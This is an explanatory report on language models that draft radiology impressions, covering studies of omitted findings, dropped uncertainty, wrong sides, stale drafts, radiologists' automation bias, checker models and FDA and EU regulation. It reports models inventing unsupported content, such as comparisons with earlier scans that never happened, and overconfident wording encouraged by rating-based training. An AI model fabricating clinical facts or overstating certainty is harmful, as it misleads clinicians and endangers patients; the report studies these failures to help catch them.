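Eminovic and colleagues name some likely causes. The models trained on radiologists' impressions that varied and were partly incomplete. The prompt focused on a score for how well blood flow returned and included no example of a good summary. The models also seem to have copied the false "no complication" from past impressions, many of which would contain that phrase because most such procedures presumably go well.

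The Moffitt study by Phadke and colleagues evaluated more recent drafts. Its average completeness scores and standard deviations show roughly how many impressions scored below the maximum of 3. When the original radiologists rated their own cases, about 12% of their own impressions did, compared with 25% of drafts by a custom model that had learned each radiologist's habits and 5% of drafts by GPT-4.1. Most of these impressions got the middle score, which meant they captured most of the significant information.

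Long findings can also cause errors. An early version of the Stanford network struggled with very long findings, according to AuntMinnie. In Berlin, two of the four models stopped mid-sentence on one long and complicated report, although the report was within their input limit. *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 100 reports each of CT, PET-CT and ultrasound from a cancer hospital in Beijing. HuatuoGPT, a small open model, cut off none of its CT drafts but 10% of its PET-CT drafts, and that share rose to 19% when the prompt also contained an example report.

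The five commercial models, in versions from January to October 2024, never cut off a draft, but their best completeness score on PET-CT was 4.31 out of 5, compared with 4.80 on CT. Whole-body PET-CT reports are long, but they also need more interpretation, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone. A missing finding is harder to notice than a cut-off sentence because the impression still looks complete.

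### "Possible embolus" or "embolus"

One small word can change how certain an impression sounds. Serapio and colleagues show the draft that got the lowest rating for style. It listed the sizes of lymph nodes and even the image numbers on which they appeared, but left out whether the findings were non-specific or raised concern about metastasis.

Models drop minority doubts for the same reason they drop minority findings. If 60% of radiologists wrote "embolus" for a certain description and 40% wrote "possible embolus", a model that always picks the likeliest wording will write "embolus" every time. General-purpose chatbots also leave out doubt because of their later training, in which developers adjust them according to people's ratings of their answers. This stage penalises uncertainty and so encourages confident answers even when they are incorrect, according to a theoretical analysis by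 Kalai and colleagues cited in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025).

The prompt can push the other way. The instructions that Khatami and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o included a list of certainty terms, each tied to a probability between under 10% and over 90%. Of its 100 PET/CT impressions, 94 contained at least one certainty term, compared with 81 of the trainees' 100. The paper adds that ChatGPT-4o used stronger terms, averaging 4.23 against 3.69 on a scale from 0 to 5. But an impression without any certainty term counted as 0. Without those, the averages are

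$$\frac{4.23}{0.94} = 4.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3.69}{0.81} = 4.6$$

so the model's terms were no stronger than the trainees'. It simply used them more often, as the prompt told it to.

The raters recorded how strong each term was, not whether it matched the findings, so neither figure is a rate of overstatement. A fixed list of terms can even create a mismatch. The radiologist who wrote "may be artefact" gave no probability, but a model using this list has to choose a term that means roughly 25%, 50% or 75%, and the referring doctor may mistake that for the radiologist's estimate.

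The raters' written comments don't settle the matter. Seven comments criticised ChatGPT-4o for "uncertainty/lack of qualifiers" and four criticised the trainees, but this heading covers both vague impressions and impressions that were too firm. (The paper calls the difference significant, with P = .046. A standard exact test on 7 and 4 out of 100 gives a P value of about .5.)

*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* found that newer models still lose expressions of doubt in plain-language summaries for patients. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often impressions drafted by models from 2025 or 2026 are more or less certain than the findings. Two radiologists could make such a count fairly simply by marking every uncertain finding in a set of reports and checking whether the draft expresses the same degree of doubt.

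### Wrong sides and invented content

In the Berlin study, 23% to 25% of each model's 100 summaries contained something the findings didn't support. The radiologists also checked individual facts, and the ranges below cover the four models.

| Fact | Summaries that included it | Share of those not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the brain | 54 to 64 | 21% to 30% |
| Artery that the doctor reopened | 71 to 84 | 36% to 41% |
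| Number of passes with the catheter | 38 to 56 | 24% to 59% |

The last column includes partly correct answers, so not all of these are outright mistakes. The side was the most frequent problem, with 51 of the 100 errors that the paper lists by type. (The paper gives 45%, apparently because its total also counts summaries with two errors a second and third time.)

Eminovic and colleagues suggest that models mix up sides and arteries because the reports repeat "left" and "right" so often and name so many arterial segments. The invented chest CT could cause the same confusion on a smaller scale, because it has an embolus on the right and a nodule on the left. A draft that puts the nodule on the right contains only words from the findings, so a check for unfamiliar words would miss the error. To catch it, a check would have to match each side with its finding.

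These rates are probably much higher than those of the tools hospitals can use now. The models were small, the researchers had compressed them further to save memory, and procedure reports differ from scan reports. A second-year trainee did most of the checking and consulted a senior colleague about discrepancies.

Invented content is much rarer in a newer, simpler task: moving the text of existing reports into templates. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), an open model did this, and trainees flagged unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). The model didn't have to decide what mattered or what it meant, which removes most of the opportunities to invent something. The model still left out some text. Among the 50 X-ray and 50 CT reports with the lowest similarity scores, the main error was incomplete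 transcription in 31 X-ray and 32 CT reports, and invented content in 1 X-ray and 3 CT reports.

Salehi and colleagues give a range of 8% to 15% for hallucinations in current radiology systems. They attribute the spread partly to differences in method, since some studies only record whether a hallucination is present while others grade its severity. The range also combines programs that process images with programs that process text, so it can't be used as the error rate of an impression tool.

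Some unsupported statements arise because the model never received the relevant facts. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) shows impressions that a fine-tuned model wrote from X-rays without an earlier scan for comparison. They included "Interval increase in bilateral pleural effusions" and a catheter in "unchanged position". Radiologists routinely compare scans, so their impressions often contain such phrases, and the model had learned to produce them even when it had nothing to compare.

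An impression tool can invent a comparison with an earlier scan when the findings don't mention one. For example, if the findings contained only "solid nodule, 9 mm", a draft might add "new" or "stable". "Stable" would make a possible cancer look like a harmless scar, and the radiologist would have to check the earlier scan to know which word was right. A draft could also record a phone call to the referring team that nobody made, and the error would then be part of the patient's record.

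Training can prevent many of these errors. Salehi and colleagues describe a project in which training on preferred and rejected outputs cut false mentions of earlier scans in chest X-ray reports 4.8-fold, leaving about a fifth of them. Hospitals can also give the model the missing facts, since a draft is unlikely to contain an invented comparison if the input includes the date and result of the earlier scan.

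Some of the plain-language summaries for patients added information that was not in the original, although the summaries scored well on average for both faithfulness and certainty.

Many invented findings, such as a cyst, do little harm, but an invented metastasis can change a patient's treatment. The *RadMatch* researchers planted errors in chest and abdominal reports, and four radiologists marked the errors they found without knowing what had been planted. The radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to be significant. Because the errors were artificial, the study doesn't show how often they occur in real drafts.

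### The main point in a long list

A draft can contain every important finding and still be a poor impression because it is too long or lists the findings in the wrong order. GPT-4.1's drafts at Moffitt had more than twice as many points as the radiologists' impressions. Longer drafts tend to score higher for completeness because they are more likely to include whatever the rater had in mind, and most quality scales would not penalise a draft for listing an embolus fifth. Phadke and colleagues collected comments on why raters preferred one impression over another, and about a quarter concerned clarity, specificity or the order of priorities.

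The Beijing study found a trade-off between completeness and conciseness. Without examples in the prompt, the five commercial models scored between 4.55 and 4.80 out of 5 for the completeness of their CT impressions and between 1.41 and 2.49 for conciseness. Adding one example report to the prompt raised the conciseness of ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, from 2.46 to 4.49 and lowered its completeness from 4.73 to 4.59. On average, the gain in conciseness outweighs the loss in completeness, but the averages don't show which findings the shorter impressions left out.

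Giving the chatbots an example didn't always help. On PET-CT reports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conciseness score fell from 2.68 to 2.06 when it was given one. Hu and colleagues chose the examples at random, and a long example may lead to a long draft. The chatbots also added explanations and disclaimers, which the researchers removed by hand before anyone rated the drafts, so the raw output was longer than what the raters saw.

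Burying important findings in a long impression does the most harm to readers in a hurry. Flint (2025) warns in *Radiology Report Risk Avoidance Reminder*, a teaching note for emergency doctors, that readers who only glance at the impression can miss important information in the body of the report. A seven-point impression recreates this problem, because a doctor who skips the findings for lack of time may also skip points five to seven.

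### Drafts that go out of date

Microsoft's instructions for Smart Impression describe two ways a draft that was correct when the software wrote it can be wrong by the time the radiologist signs it.

Automatic mode drafts the impression only once, so the impression can contradict findings that the radiologist corrects later. Suppose it drafts "Possible small embolus in the right lower lobe", and the radiologist then looks again at the blurred artery, decides that the dark gap is an artefact, and corrects the findings. The signed report will have no filling defect in the findings but a possible embolus in the impression. It is more dangerous when the radiologist adds a finding after the draft appears, such as a second nodule, because the impression will omit it and most referring doctors will read the impression first.

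The closest available figure to a rate comes from Rad AI, which says radiologists change the findings in 5% of reports while reviewing the draft impression. For a radiologist with 100 reports a day, that would mean rechecking five drafts. The figure is the company's own and is for a different product, and a radiologist who is already reviewing the impression will probably correct both sections. Later changes by someone else carry more risk, for example when a senior doctor edits the findings of a trainee whose impression came from the software.

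Each new draft also replaces whatever the impression and recommendation fields hold. If a radiologist has entered "Patient has declined biopsy; repeat CT at 3 months", which cannot be inferred from the findings, generating a draft may replace it with the standard advice to consider tissue sampling.

Radiologists can replace an outdated draft by generating a new one, but they lose any corrections they made to the old one. If a radiologist changes "embolus" back to "possible embolus", then adds a nodule to the findings and regenerates the impression, the new draft may omit "possible" again. Adding the nodule to the impression by hand is safer.

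The instructions describe how the software behaves, but not how often these problems reach a signed report. Manual mode is the default, which lowers the first risk because a radiologist will usually ask for a draft only after finishing the findings. Software could lower it further by showing a warning if the findings have been edited since the last draft.

### Radiologists' own mismatches

Radiologists' own impressions also leave out findings. At one academic hospital, 3,401 chest CT reports from October 2009 to September 2010 mentioned a lung nodule in the findings, but only 2,162 reports mentioned one in the impression, 36% fewer. Much of this gap must be deliberate, because many nodules are tiny or have not changed for years.

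In the 2014 review of CT pulmonary angiograms, 12 of the 96 patients who needed follow-up had the nodule reported in the findings but not in the impression. If that is typical, radiologists leave roughly one in eight of the nodules that need follow-up out of the impression. Twelve patients at a single hospital is a small basis for the estimate, but it suggests that a draft can be an improvement without being perfect. A program that only carried every nodule over 6 mm into the impression, if it did so reliably, would have caught most of the 12.

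The Ottawa study comes closest to a direct comparison for other kinds of disagreement, because its raters judged each impression against the findings of the same report. ChatGPT-4o and the trainees did about equally well. Among the trainees, radiology residents with little experience of nuclear medicine wrote 4 faulty impressions out of 26, while the more experienced fellows wrote 5 out of 74. No senior doctor had yet reviewed any of these impressions, so the rate of faults in signed reports is probably lower.

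Experienced radiologists also find fault with their own impressions. Judging by their scores, the four Moffitt radiologists, who didn't know when they were rating their own work, considered about 14% of their own impressions less than fully correct, compared with 12% of the custom model's drafts and 13% of GPT-4.1's. Some of the faults they found in their own impressions may be real mistakes, and others a change of mind. In San Francisco, too, radiologists wrote some of the impressions that received the lowest possible accuracy score, 1 out of 4.

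In these two studies, the drafts and the radiologists' impressions are similarly correct, and they differ most clearly in what they leave out. But human and software errors may be spread differently across reports. A tired radiologist occasionally forgets a nodule that a colleague would probably have remembered. A model's blind spot for some kind of finding will affect every similar report at every hospital that uses the model. That also makes the error easier to find and fix, if someone looks for it.

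### How much harm the errors could do

Raters have generally judged the potential for harm to be low. In the Ottawa study, they thought 3 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 impressions and 4 of the trainees' could negatively affect the patient. With numbers this small, the study could easily have missed a twofold difference in risk.

At Moffitt, independent radiologists rated the custom model's drafts highest for likelihood of harm, with an average of 1.14 on a scale that started at 1. Nearly all of the ratings were 1, so this average implies that about one in seven drafts received a higher rating. Impressions written by radiologists averaged 1.11, which implies that about one in nine did. Oncologists saw slightly less potential for harm in GPT-4.1's long impressions than in the other two kinds, perhaps because the long ones included more of the findings.

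The raters' agreement on which impressions were risky was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.05 and 0.12 for the harm questions, though alpha is as hard to interpret here as it was for correctness. Even so, when radiologists disagree about whether a draft is risky, their average rating is a poor guide to what would happen to the patient.

The *RadMatch* results suggest that such judgments also depend on how many other errors a report contains. The radiologists dismissed 83% of invented findings as insignificant in reports with one or two planted errors, but 65% in reports with five to seven. The planted findings may have differed, or people may judge an error more harshly after noticing several others. In either case, a rating of harm measures a reader's reaction to a text. *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports* similarly warns that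 high marks for completeness and precision don't show that a report restructured by a language model is free of omissions or left-right errors.

No study in this field has followed patients to see whether an error in a draft led to a wrong treatment or a missed cancer. Phadke and colleagues acknowledge that expert opinion may underestimate rare but serious failures. If one draft in 500 contained a dangerous error, for example, a sample of 200 reports would have a 67% chance of containing none, but a hospital that drafts 100,000 impressions a year would get about 200 with such an error.

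## Are errors in a draft caught before the report is signed?

A radiologist has to approve every draft impression, so an error reaches the patient only if the radiologist misses it. *For the record*, a review of voice software in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors are probably easier to spot than wrong conclusions, though, because they often produce a sentence that makes no sense, while an impression that omits a nodule still reads well.

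### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described this automation bias in aviation. The clearest measurement in radiology comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

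| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment exaggerates some features of daily work, since a department would soon drop a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. But radiologists may trust a tool more if it is seldom wrong, which would make its errors harder to catch. Warnings may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites evidence that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

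All of this evidence concerns images. A draft impression has an advantage over a suggestion on a mammogram because it normally appears after the radiologist has looked at the scan and dictated the findings. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* includes an initial reading without AI among its safeguards. The draft can't stop the radiologist from seeing a nodule, but it can affect whether the impression mentions the nodule and how firmly it words the diagnosis. The same article suggests that readers record their own impression before seeing the AI's. With impression software, that would use up most of the time saved.

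### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because the draft contains nothing to compare with the findings. A radiologist can check the statements in a three-point draft by looking up three things. Checking it for omissions means going through all the findings, nine or ten in the invented chest CT, and deciding whether each belongs in the impression. Most don't, so a missing finding rarely looks suspicious.

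A mammography study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham shows a similar asymmetry. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases on their own and again six weeks later with commercial AI software, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. For the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it.

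False alarms did much less damage. On normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity, the share they correctly left alone, rose from 21% to 39%. The readers apparently dismissed many of the marks, and they may have taken the lack of a mark elsewhere as reassurance. A draft impression that leaves out a nodule could likewise reassure a radiologist who had been unsure whether to mention it. The study was a pilot, and its cases contained far more software errors than a normal day would.

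### Planted errors in chest CT drafts

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, a study of simulated drafts for chest CT, is the most direct test of review in radiology reporting. One qualified radiologist and two trainees each reported 20 scans, half from a normal template and half from a draft. The researchers used GPT-4 to build the drafts from the original reports, then planted one to three errors in the drafts for half the cases. An experienced radiologist counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports. Drafts cut reporting time by about a quarter.

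Reports that began as drafts averaged 0.27 errors (about 8 in 30 reports), and those that began as templates averaged 0.38 (about 11 in 29). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a rough 95% interval for the effect of the drafts runs from 72% fewer errors to 75% more. A study would need about 200 reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase. The result therefore gives little assurance that the readers caught the planted errors. The paper also doesn't report how many of the planted errors remained in the signed reports, which would have answered the question more directly.

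The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, real or not, so an invented nodule was easier to catch than a removed one. Where GPT-4 had removed a nodule, the draft showed only the template's normal sentence, without a highlight. A real drafting tool could use the same highlighting, but it would draw readers' attention to the findings in the draft, not to missing ones. Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.

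### Reports signed with Aidoc's drafts

Much larger numbers come from Aidoc, a company that sells radiology AI. On November 30, 2026, it released preliminary results for First Read, software that drafts whole reports from the images. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 signed CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which had involved First Read, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

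| Scan | Clinically significant discrepancies without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% |

These results suggest that drafts needn't make signed reports worse, and Northwestern's smaller review likewise scored reports written with and without drafts about equally. But these results measure the net effect. Software that analyses the images can point out a fracture the radiologist overlooked, and that benefit could outweigh the errors radiologists fail to remove from its drafts. An impression tool can't offset its errors this way, because it works only from what the radiologist has already reported.

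Aidoc developed First Read and published the figures itself, so it is worth waiting for the full study, especially to see how the company assigned cases to the two groups. If radiologists chose when to use the software, easier scans or more careful readers could explain part of the gap.

### When a wrong draft exposes a wrong finding

A draft impression may also help radiologists catch their own errors. Suppose a radiologist dictates the 9 mm nodule as 9 cm. The slip is easy to overlook in a long findings section. A draft that follows the findings would repeat it in the impression as "9 cm mass in the left upper lobe, suspicious for cancer," where the radiologist is most likely to look and the error would be hard to miss.

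Rad AI reports that radiologists change the findings in about 5% of reports while reviewing its drafts. Some of these changes must correct real mistakes. Without a draft, the radiologist might have written a correct impression from memory and left the wrong finding in the report. But not every change is a correction, and nobody has published a comparison of findings errors in reports signed with and without impression software.

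The benefit also depends on the type of error. Slips that produce a reassuring conclusion, such as a template's leftover "normal", don't stand out the way slips that produce an alarming one do.

### Comparing the impression with the findings

Software can do some of the checking, but it has to compare the impression and the findings in both directions. For each sentence in the impression, it looks for support in the findings, which can expose a wrong side, an invented diagnosis or a lost "possible". For each finding, it checks whether the impression mentions it and, if not, whether the omission matters. Deciding whether an omission matters takes clinical judgment. A program without that judgment would flag the gallstones in the invented chest CT every time, and radiologists would learn to ignore the program.

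In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) at Oxford trained small language models for this comparison. They started with 30,633 cancer reports and planted errors only in the conclusions. Some errors changed the side, the body part or the severity. Others replaced the whole conclusion with one from another report, or swapped a conclusion that described disease with one that reported no significant findings.

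Training had three stages. The models first learned to fill in hidden words in PET/CT reports, then to tell a matching pair of findings and conclusion from a random pair, and only then to recognise the planted errors. The early practice was essential. A model with 15 million parameters had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% without it, close to guessing, and 94.4% with it. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors found and the share of correct reports left alone.)

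That small model beat the best prompted general-purpose model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which reached 84.0%. After fine-tuning on the same task, Llama also reached 94.4%. A hospital could therefore run an accurate checker on modest computers if it has enough of its own reports to train it. The planted errors did not include two of the most worrying faults in draft impressions, which are leaving one finding out of an otherwise correct conclusion and deleting an expression of doubt.

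A text checker also can't detect findings the radiologist overlooked. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) tests a checker that receives a report along with an image classifier's scores for nine findings. The checker should flag, for example, a report that states there is no fluid around the lungs when the classifier gives fluid a high score. The test counts that flag as correct even if the classifier was wrong, so it measures whether the report agrees with the classifier, not whether the report is true of the patient. The test also treats uncertain wording paired with a high score as an error, so a checker might flag "may be artefact" in the invented chest CT and prompt the radiologist to remove a justified doubt.

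### Language models as proofreaders

Hospitals can also ask a general-purpose model to proofread, but studies of this have reached conflicting conclusions. Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) were favourable in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, while Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) were not in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*. Both teams planted errors in reports, whereas two later studies used errors that radiologists had made in their own work. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected these from records of corrected reports in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked three months of X-ray, CT and MRI reports from a hospital in Kunming, excluding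 emergency scans.

| Study | Errors | Best model | Errors found | Correct reports flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salam and colleagues | 397, planted | GPT-4o | 88% | almost none |
| Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues | 1,024, planted | GPT-4.1 | 66.5% | not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | 120, real | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |
| Wang and colleagues | in 4,431 of 95,582 reports, real | Qwen3 | 99% of faulty reports | about 1% |

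The two planted-error studies disagree largely because they planted different kinds of errors. GPT-4.1 did worst on physiologically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, finding 34% to 48% of them depending on the type of scan. It also missed about half of the wrong locations in MRI reports. Some of those may be undetectable from the text alone. If a report mentions the right frontal lobe only once and the researchers change it to the left, nothing else in the report contradicts the change.

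Draft impressions are more likely to contradict the findings, and the studies roughly agree on how often models catch that kind of error. GPT-4.1 found about 79% of the diagnostic inconsistencies, averaged over all scans, and GPT-4o found 76% of the mismatches between findings and impression. Neither rate is high enough for a radiologist to skip the check. Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues also gave the models only faulty reports, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

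The prompt also matters. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues used a plain prompt without examples to measure the models' baseline ability. Zhou and colleagues refined theirs repeatedly on 100 reports. Their prompt had the model split each report into sentences, review them one by one, and check the anatomy and medical terms. With this prompt, DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the errors in a validation set, compared with 80% for junior and 78% for senior radiologists. It found 97% of the wrong locations but only 78% of the omissions and 53% of the additions. These rates may overstate DeepSeek-R1's performance, because the team used it to help find candidate errors for the reference list. A senior radiologist reviewed the list, but an error that both people and DeepSeek-R1 had missed would not be on it.

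In the Kunming study, by far the largest, Alibaba's open model Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct. It was weaker on the errors that matter most for impressions. Its labels were correct 83% of the time for omissions, which here include findings missing from the impression and diagnoses with no basis in the findings, and 75% of the time for contradictions between the findings and the impression.

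Other hospitals may not see the same performance. The two senior radiologists who set the reference standard agreed on faulty reports only about 79% of the time before discussing them, so it is surprising that a model matched their joint verdict on 99%. Qwen3's accuracy also rose from 0.96 on the 10,000 randomly chosen reports that the team used to select a model to 0.99 on the full set. The mix of scans doesn't explain the rise, so the prompt or the scoring may have changed. A program that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of about 0.95.

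In the same study, junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior radiologists had reviewed them in routine work, yet 4.6% contained an error that a careful reader could find from the text alone. Many of the errors were trivial, such as wrong numbering, but apparently neither doctor had caught them.

### False alarms

A proofreader is useful only if radiologists take its warnings seriously, and that depends on how many are correct. If a share $p$ of reports contains an error, the checker finds a share $s$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the correct reports, then:

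$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Here are the results for the two kinds of checker in the Oxford study.

| Reports with an error | Small trained model ($s$ = 94.7%, $f$ = 5.8%) | Llama 3.3 with a prompt ($s$ = 84.6%, $f$ = 14.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 6% |
| 5% | 46% | 24% |
| 10% | 64% | 40% |

At a 1% error rate, six out of seven flags from even the better checker would be false alarms. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, found the same problem in practice. They ran 1,000 ordinary hospital reports through OpenAI's o3 with a single prompt. It flagged 192 reports, and reviewers confirmed an error in only 12.

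Kim and colleagues then split the work into three passes. A small model removed everything except the findings and the impression, o3 listed possible errors, and o3 then rechecked each one in context to remove false alarms. This system flagged 88 reports, and 14 of them had real errors. There were still about five false alarms for each correct flag, but the system more than halved the number of reports that a person had to review. Nobody checked the reports that the software didn't flag, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

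Checkers should do better on drafts than on signed reports because drafts contain more errors. In the Ottawa study of PET/CT impressions, raters judged 8% of the impressions from ChatGPT-4o incorrect. At that rate, most flags from the small Oxford model would be right. The software can also check a draft before the radiologist sees it, so a false alarm takes up a few seconds of computing rather than the radiologist's attention.

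In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on a related task. They had six current models write documents such as tumour board summaries and follow-up records for invented patients. Nearly half of the runs included a document with a misleading statement. Before each entry went into the record, fixed rules checked, for instance, that its sources existed and were up to date. In one version, a language model then checked the entry for changes in certainty, missing negations, contradictions and omissions. A blocked entry went back to the model that wrote it with a reason, for up to two revisions.

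| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
| Plus fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Plus fixed rules and a language model | 13.2% |

The full set of safeguards prevented about a third of the serious errors. About two-thirds of their blocks were unnecessary, yet the models completed their tasks about as often as before. The error rates don't apply to impressions, because the tasks were different and the researchers built misleading statements into many of the cases. But the models had usually opened the misleading document and misjudged it, so more access to the patient's record won't by itself prevent errors.

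### What a department can do

A department needs to test a tool on its own reports, including long ones and rare diagnoses, rather than rely on the vendor's average score. The University of California San Francisco model scored much lower on reports from a second hospital in the same institution. The test must also be large, because if one draft in 500 contains a dangerous error, a department would have to check about 1,500 drafts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

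Testing a drafting tool once isn't enough, because its underlying model can change. Eminovic and colleagues note that OpenAI offered no fixed version of one of the models they used, so the company could update it without changing its name. A tool built on such a model could behave differently from one week to the next.

Monitoring is easiest if the department stores both the draft and the signed text. The edits show which errors radiologists catch, and whether a particular kind, such as the omission of "possible", is becoming more common, but not which errors they miss. If a radiologist signed a draft unchanged, it may have had no errors, or the radiologist may not have read it. Similarly, a falling edit rate could mean either better drafts or less careful review.

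A second radiologist can tell these apart by checking a random sample of the original drafts against the findings, without seeing the signed versions. If the second radiologist finds 50 serious errors in 1,000 drafts, and the first radiologists had corrected 40 of them in the signed reports, then review catches about 80% of serious errors. Departments need this number most, but no study of impression software has published it. Signing times are a cruder check. A 40-word impression takes about ten seconds to read, so a radiologist who signs a draft after two seconds has probably not reviewed it.

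Whether ordinary practices can keep this up is uncertain. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, mentions an interview in which the radiologist Nina Kottler discussed the question for private practices.

A check that runs only when the draft appears can't detect a conflict that the radiologist creates later by correcting the findings. The software should repeat the check on the final text at signing, which would also cover sentences the radiologist wrote by hand. If it then offers a new draft, it should show what would change, so that the radiologist doesn't lose an earlier correction.

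Training and working conditions also affect whether radiologists catch errors. According to Dratsch in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, automation bias may weaken if software shows the probability of its output, if users learn how it produces that output, and if they feel accountable for their own decisions. Accountability would help little in a department that expects radiologists to use all the time they save to read more scans.

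### How regulators treat drafting software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. According to FDA slides, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including some clinical decision support software, which advises health professionals. The FDA interprets the law in nonbinding guidance, currently *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 29 to replace a version from January 6.

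The guidance includes an example that matches impression drafting almost exactly. Software analyses a radiologist's findings and proposes a summary for the report, which may include a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A health professional should then review, revise and finalise the text. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes the example. The consultancy Hardian Health, in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, points out that the guidance concerns what software is for, not how it works, so a rule table and a language model should be treated the same way.

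This permission depends on the FDA choosing not to enforce device requirements, since its interpretation of the law hasn't changed, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The policy covers software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the FDA hasn't defined how developers should judge that. The Fleischner Society lists three options for the nodule in the invented chest CT, so a draft that named only PET/CT might fall outside the policy, while one that listed all three should be safer.

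Software that analyses images remains a regulated device under the new guidance, as ACR reads it. In one of the guidance's examples, listed by National Law Review, software that proposes treatment plans for patients with cognitive impairment falls outside device rules unless the same function also analyses their PET scans. A company that added image analysis to an impression tool could therefore bring the product under those rules. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts text from chest X-rays, is regulated as a device. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that First Read received the designation in June 2026. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't permit sale, and Aidoc still called the product investigational in November.

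The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no equivalent example for radiology summaries. Its Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, which requires an assessment by an outside body. Classification depends heavily on the manufacturer's stated purpose. A tool that names a diagnosis and recommends a biopsy seems to fit the rule, while one that only moves the radiologist's sentences under new headings might not. The same product could need an outside assessment in Europe but not in the United States.

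In a 2024 joint statement on developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools, the American, Canadian, European and Australasian radiology societies and the Radiological Society of North America urged departments to evaluate a tool before adopting it and to keep monitoring its performance and safety afterwards. The statement covers radiology AI in general, and most of its readers probably had image analysis in mind.

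### Who answers for the signed text

The radiologist who signs the report is responsible for it. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes human oversight as keeping responsibility for the final interpretation with the radiologist. Vendors take the same position. Rad AI states in a public registry entry for its product that radiologists are expected to review and confirm the impression before they sign. These statements don't settle how a court would divide blame if, for example, a hospital had ignored repeated complaints about a tool, or a company had changed its model without telling customers.

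Both the FDA's policy and the vendors' terms rely on radiologists to catch errors when they review drafts. Rad AI's software processes about 5 million reports a month. If one draft in 500 contained a dangerous error and radiologists caught 90% of these errors, about 1,000 a month would still reach signed reports. Both rates are guesses, but hospitals could measure the catch rate themselves.
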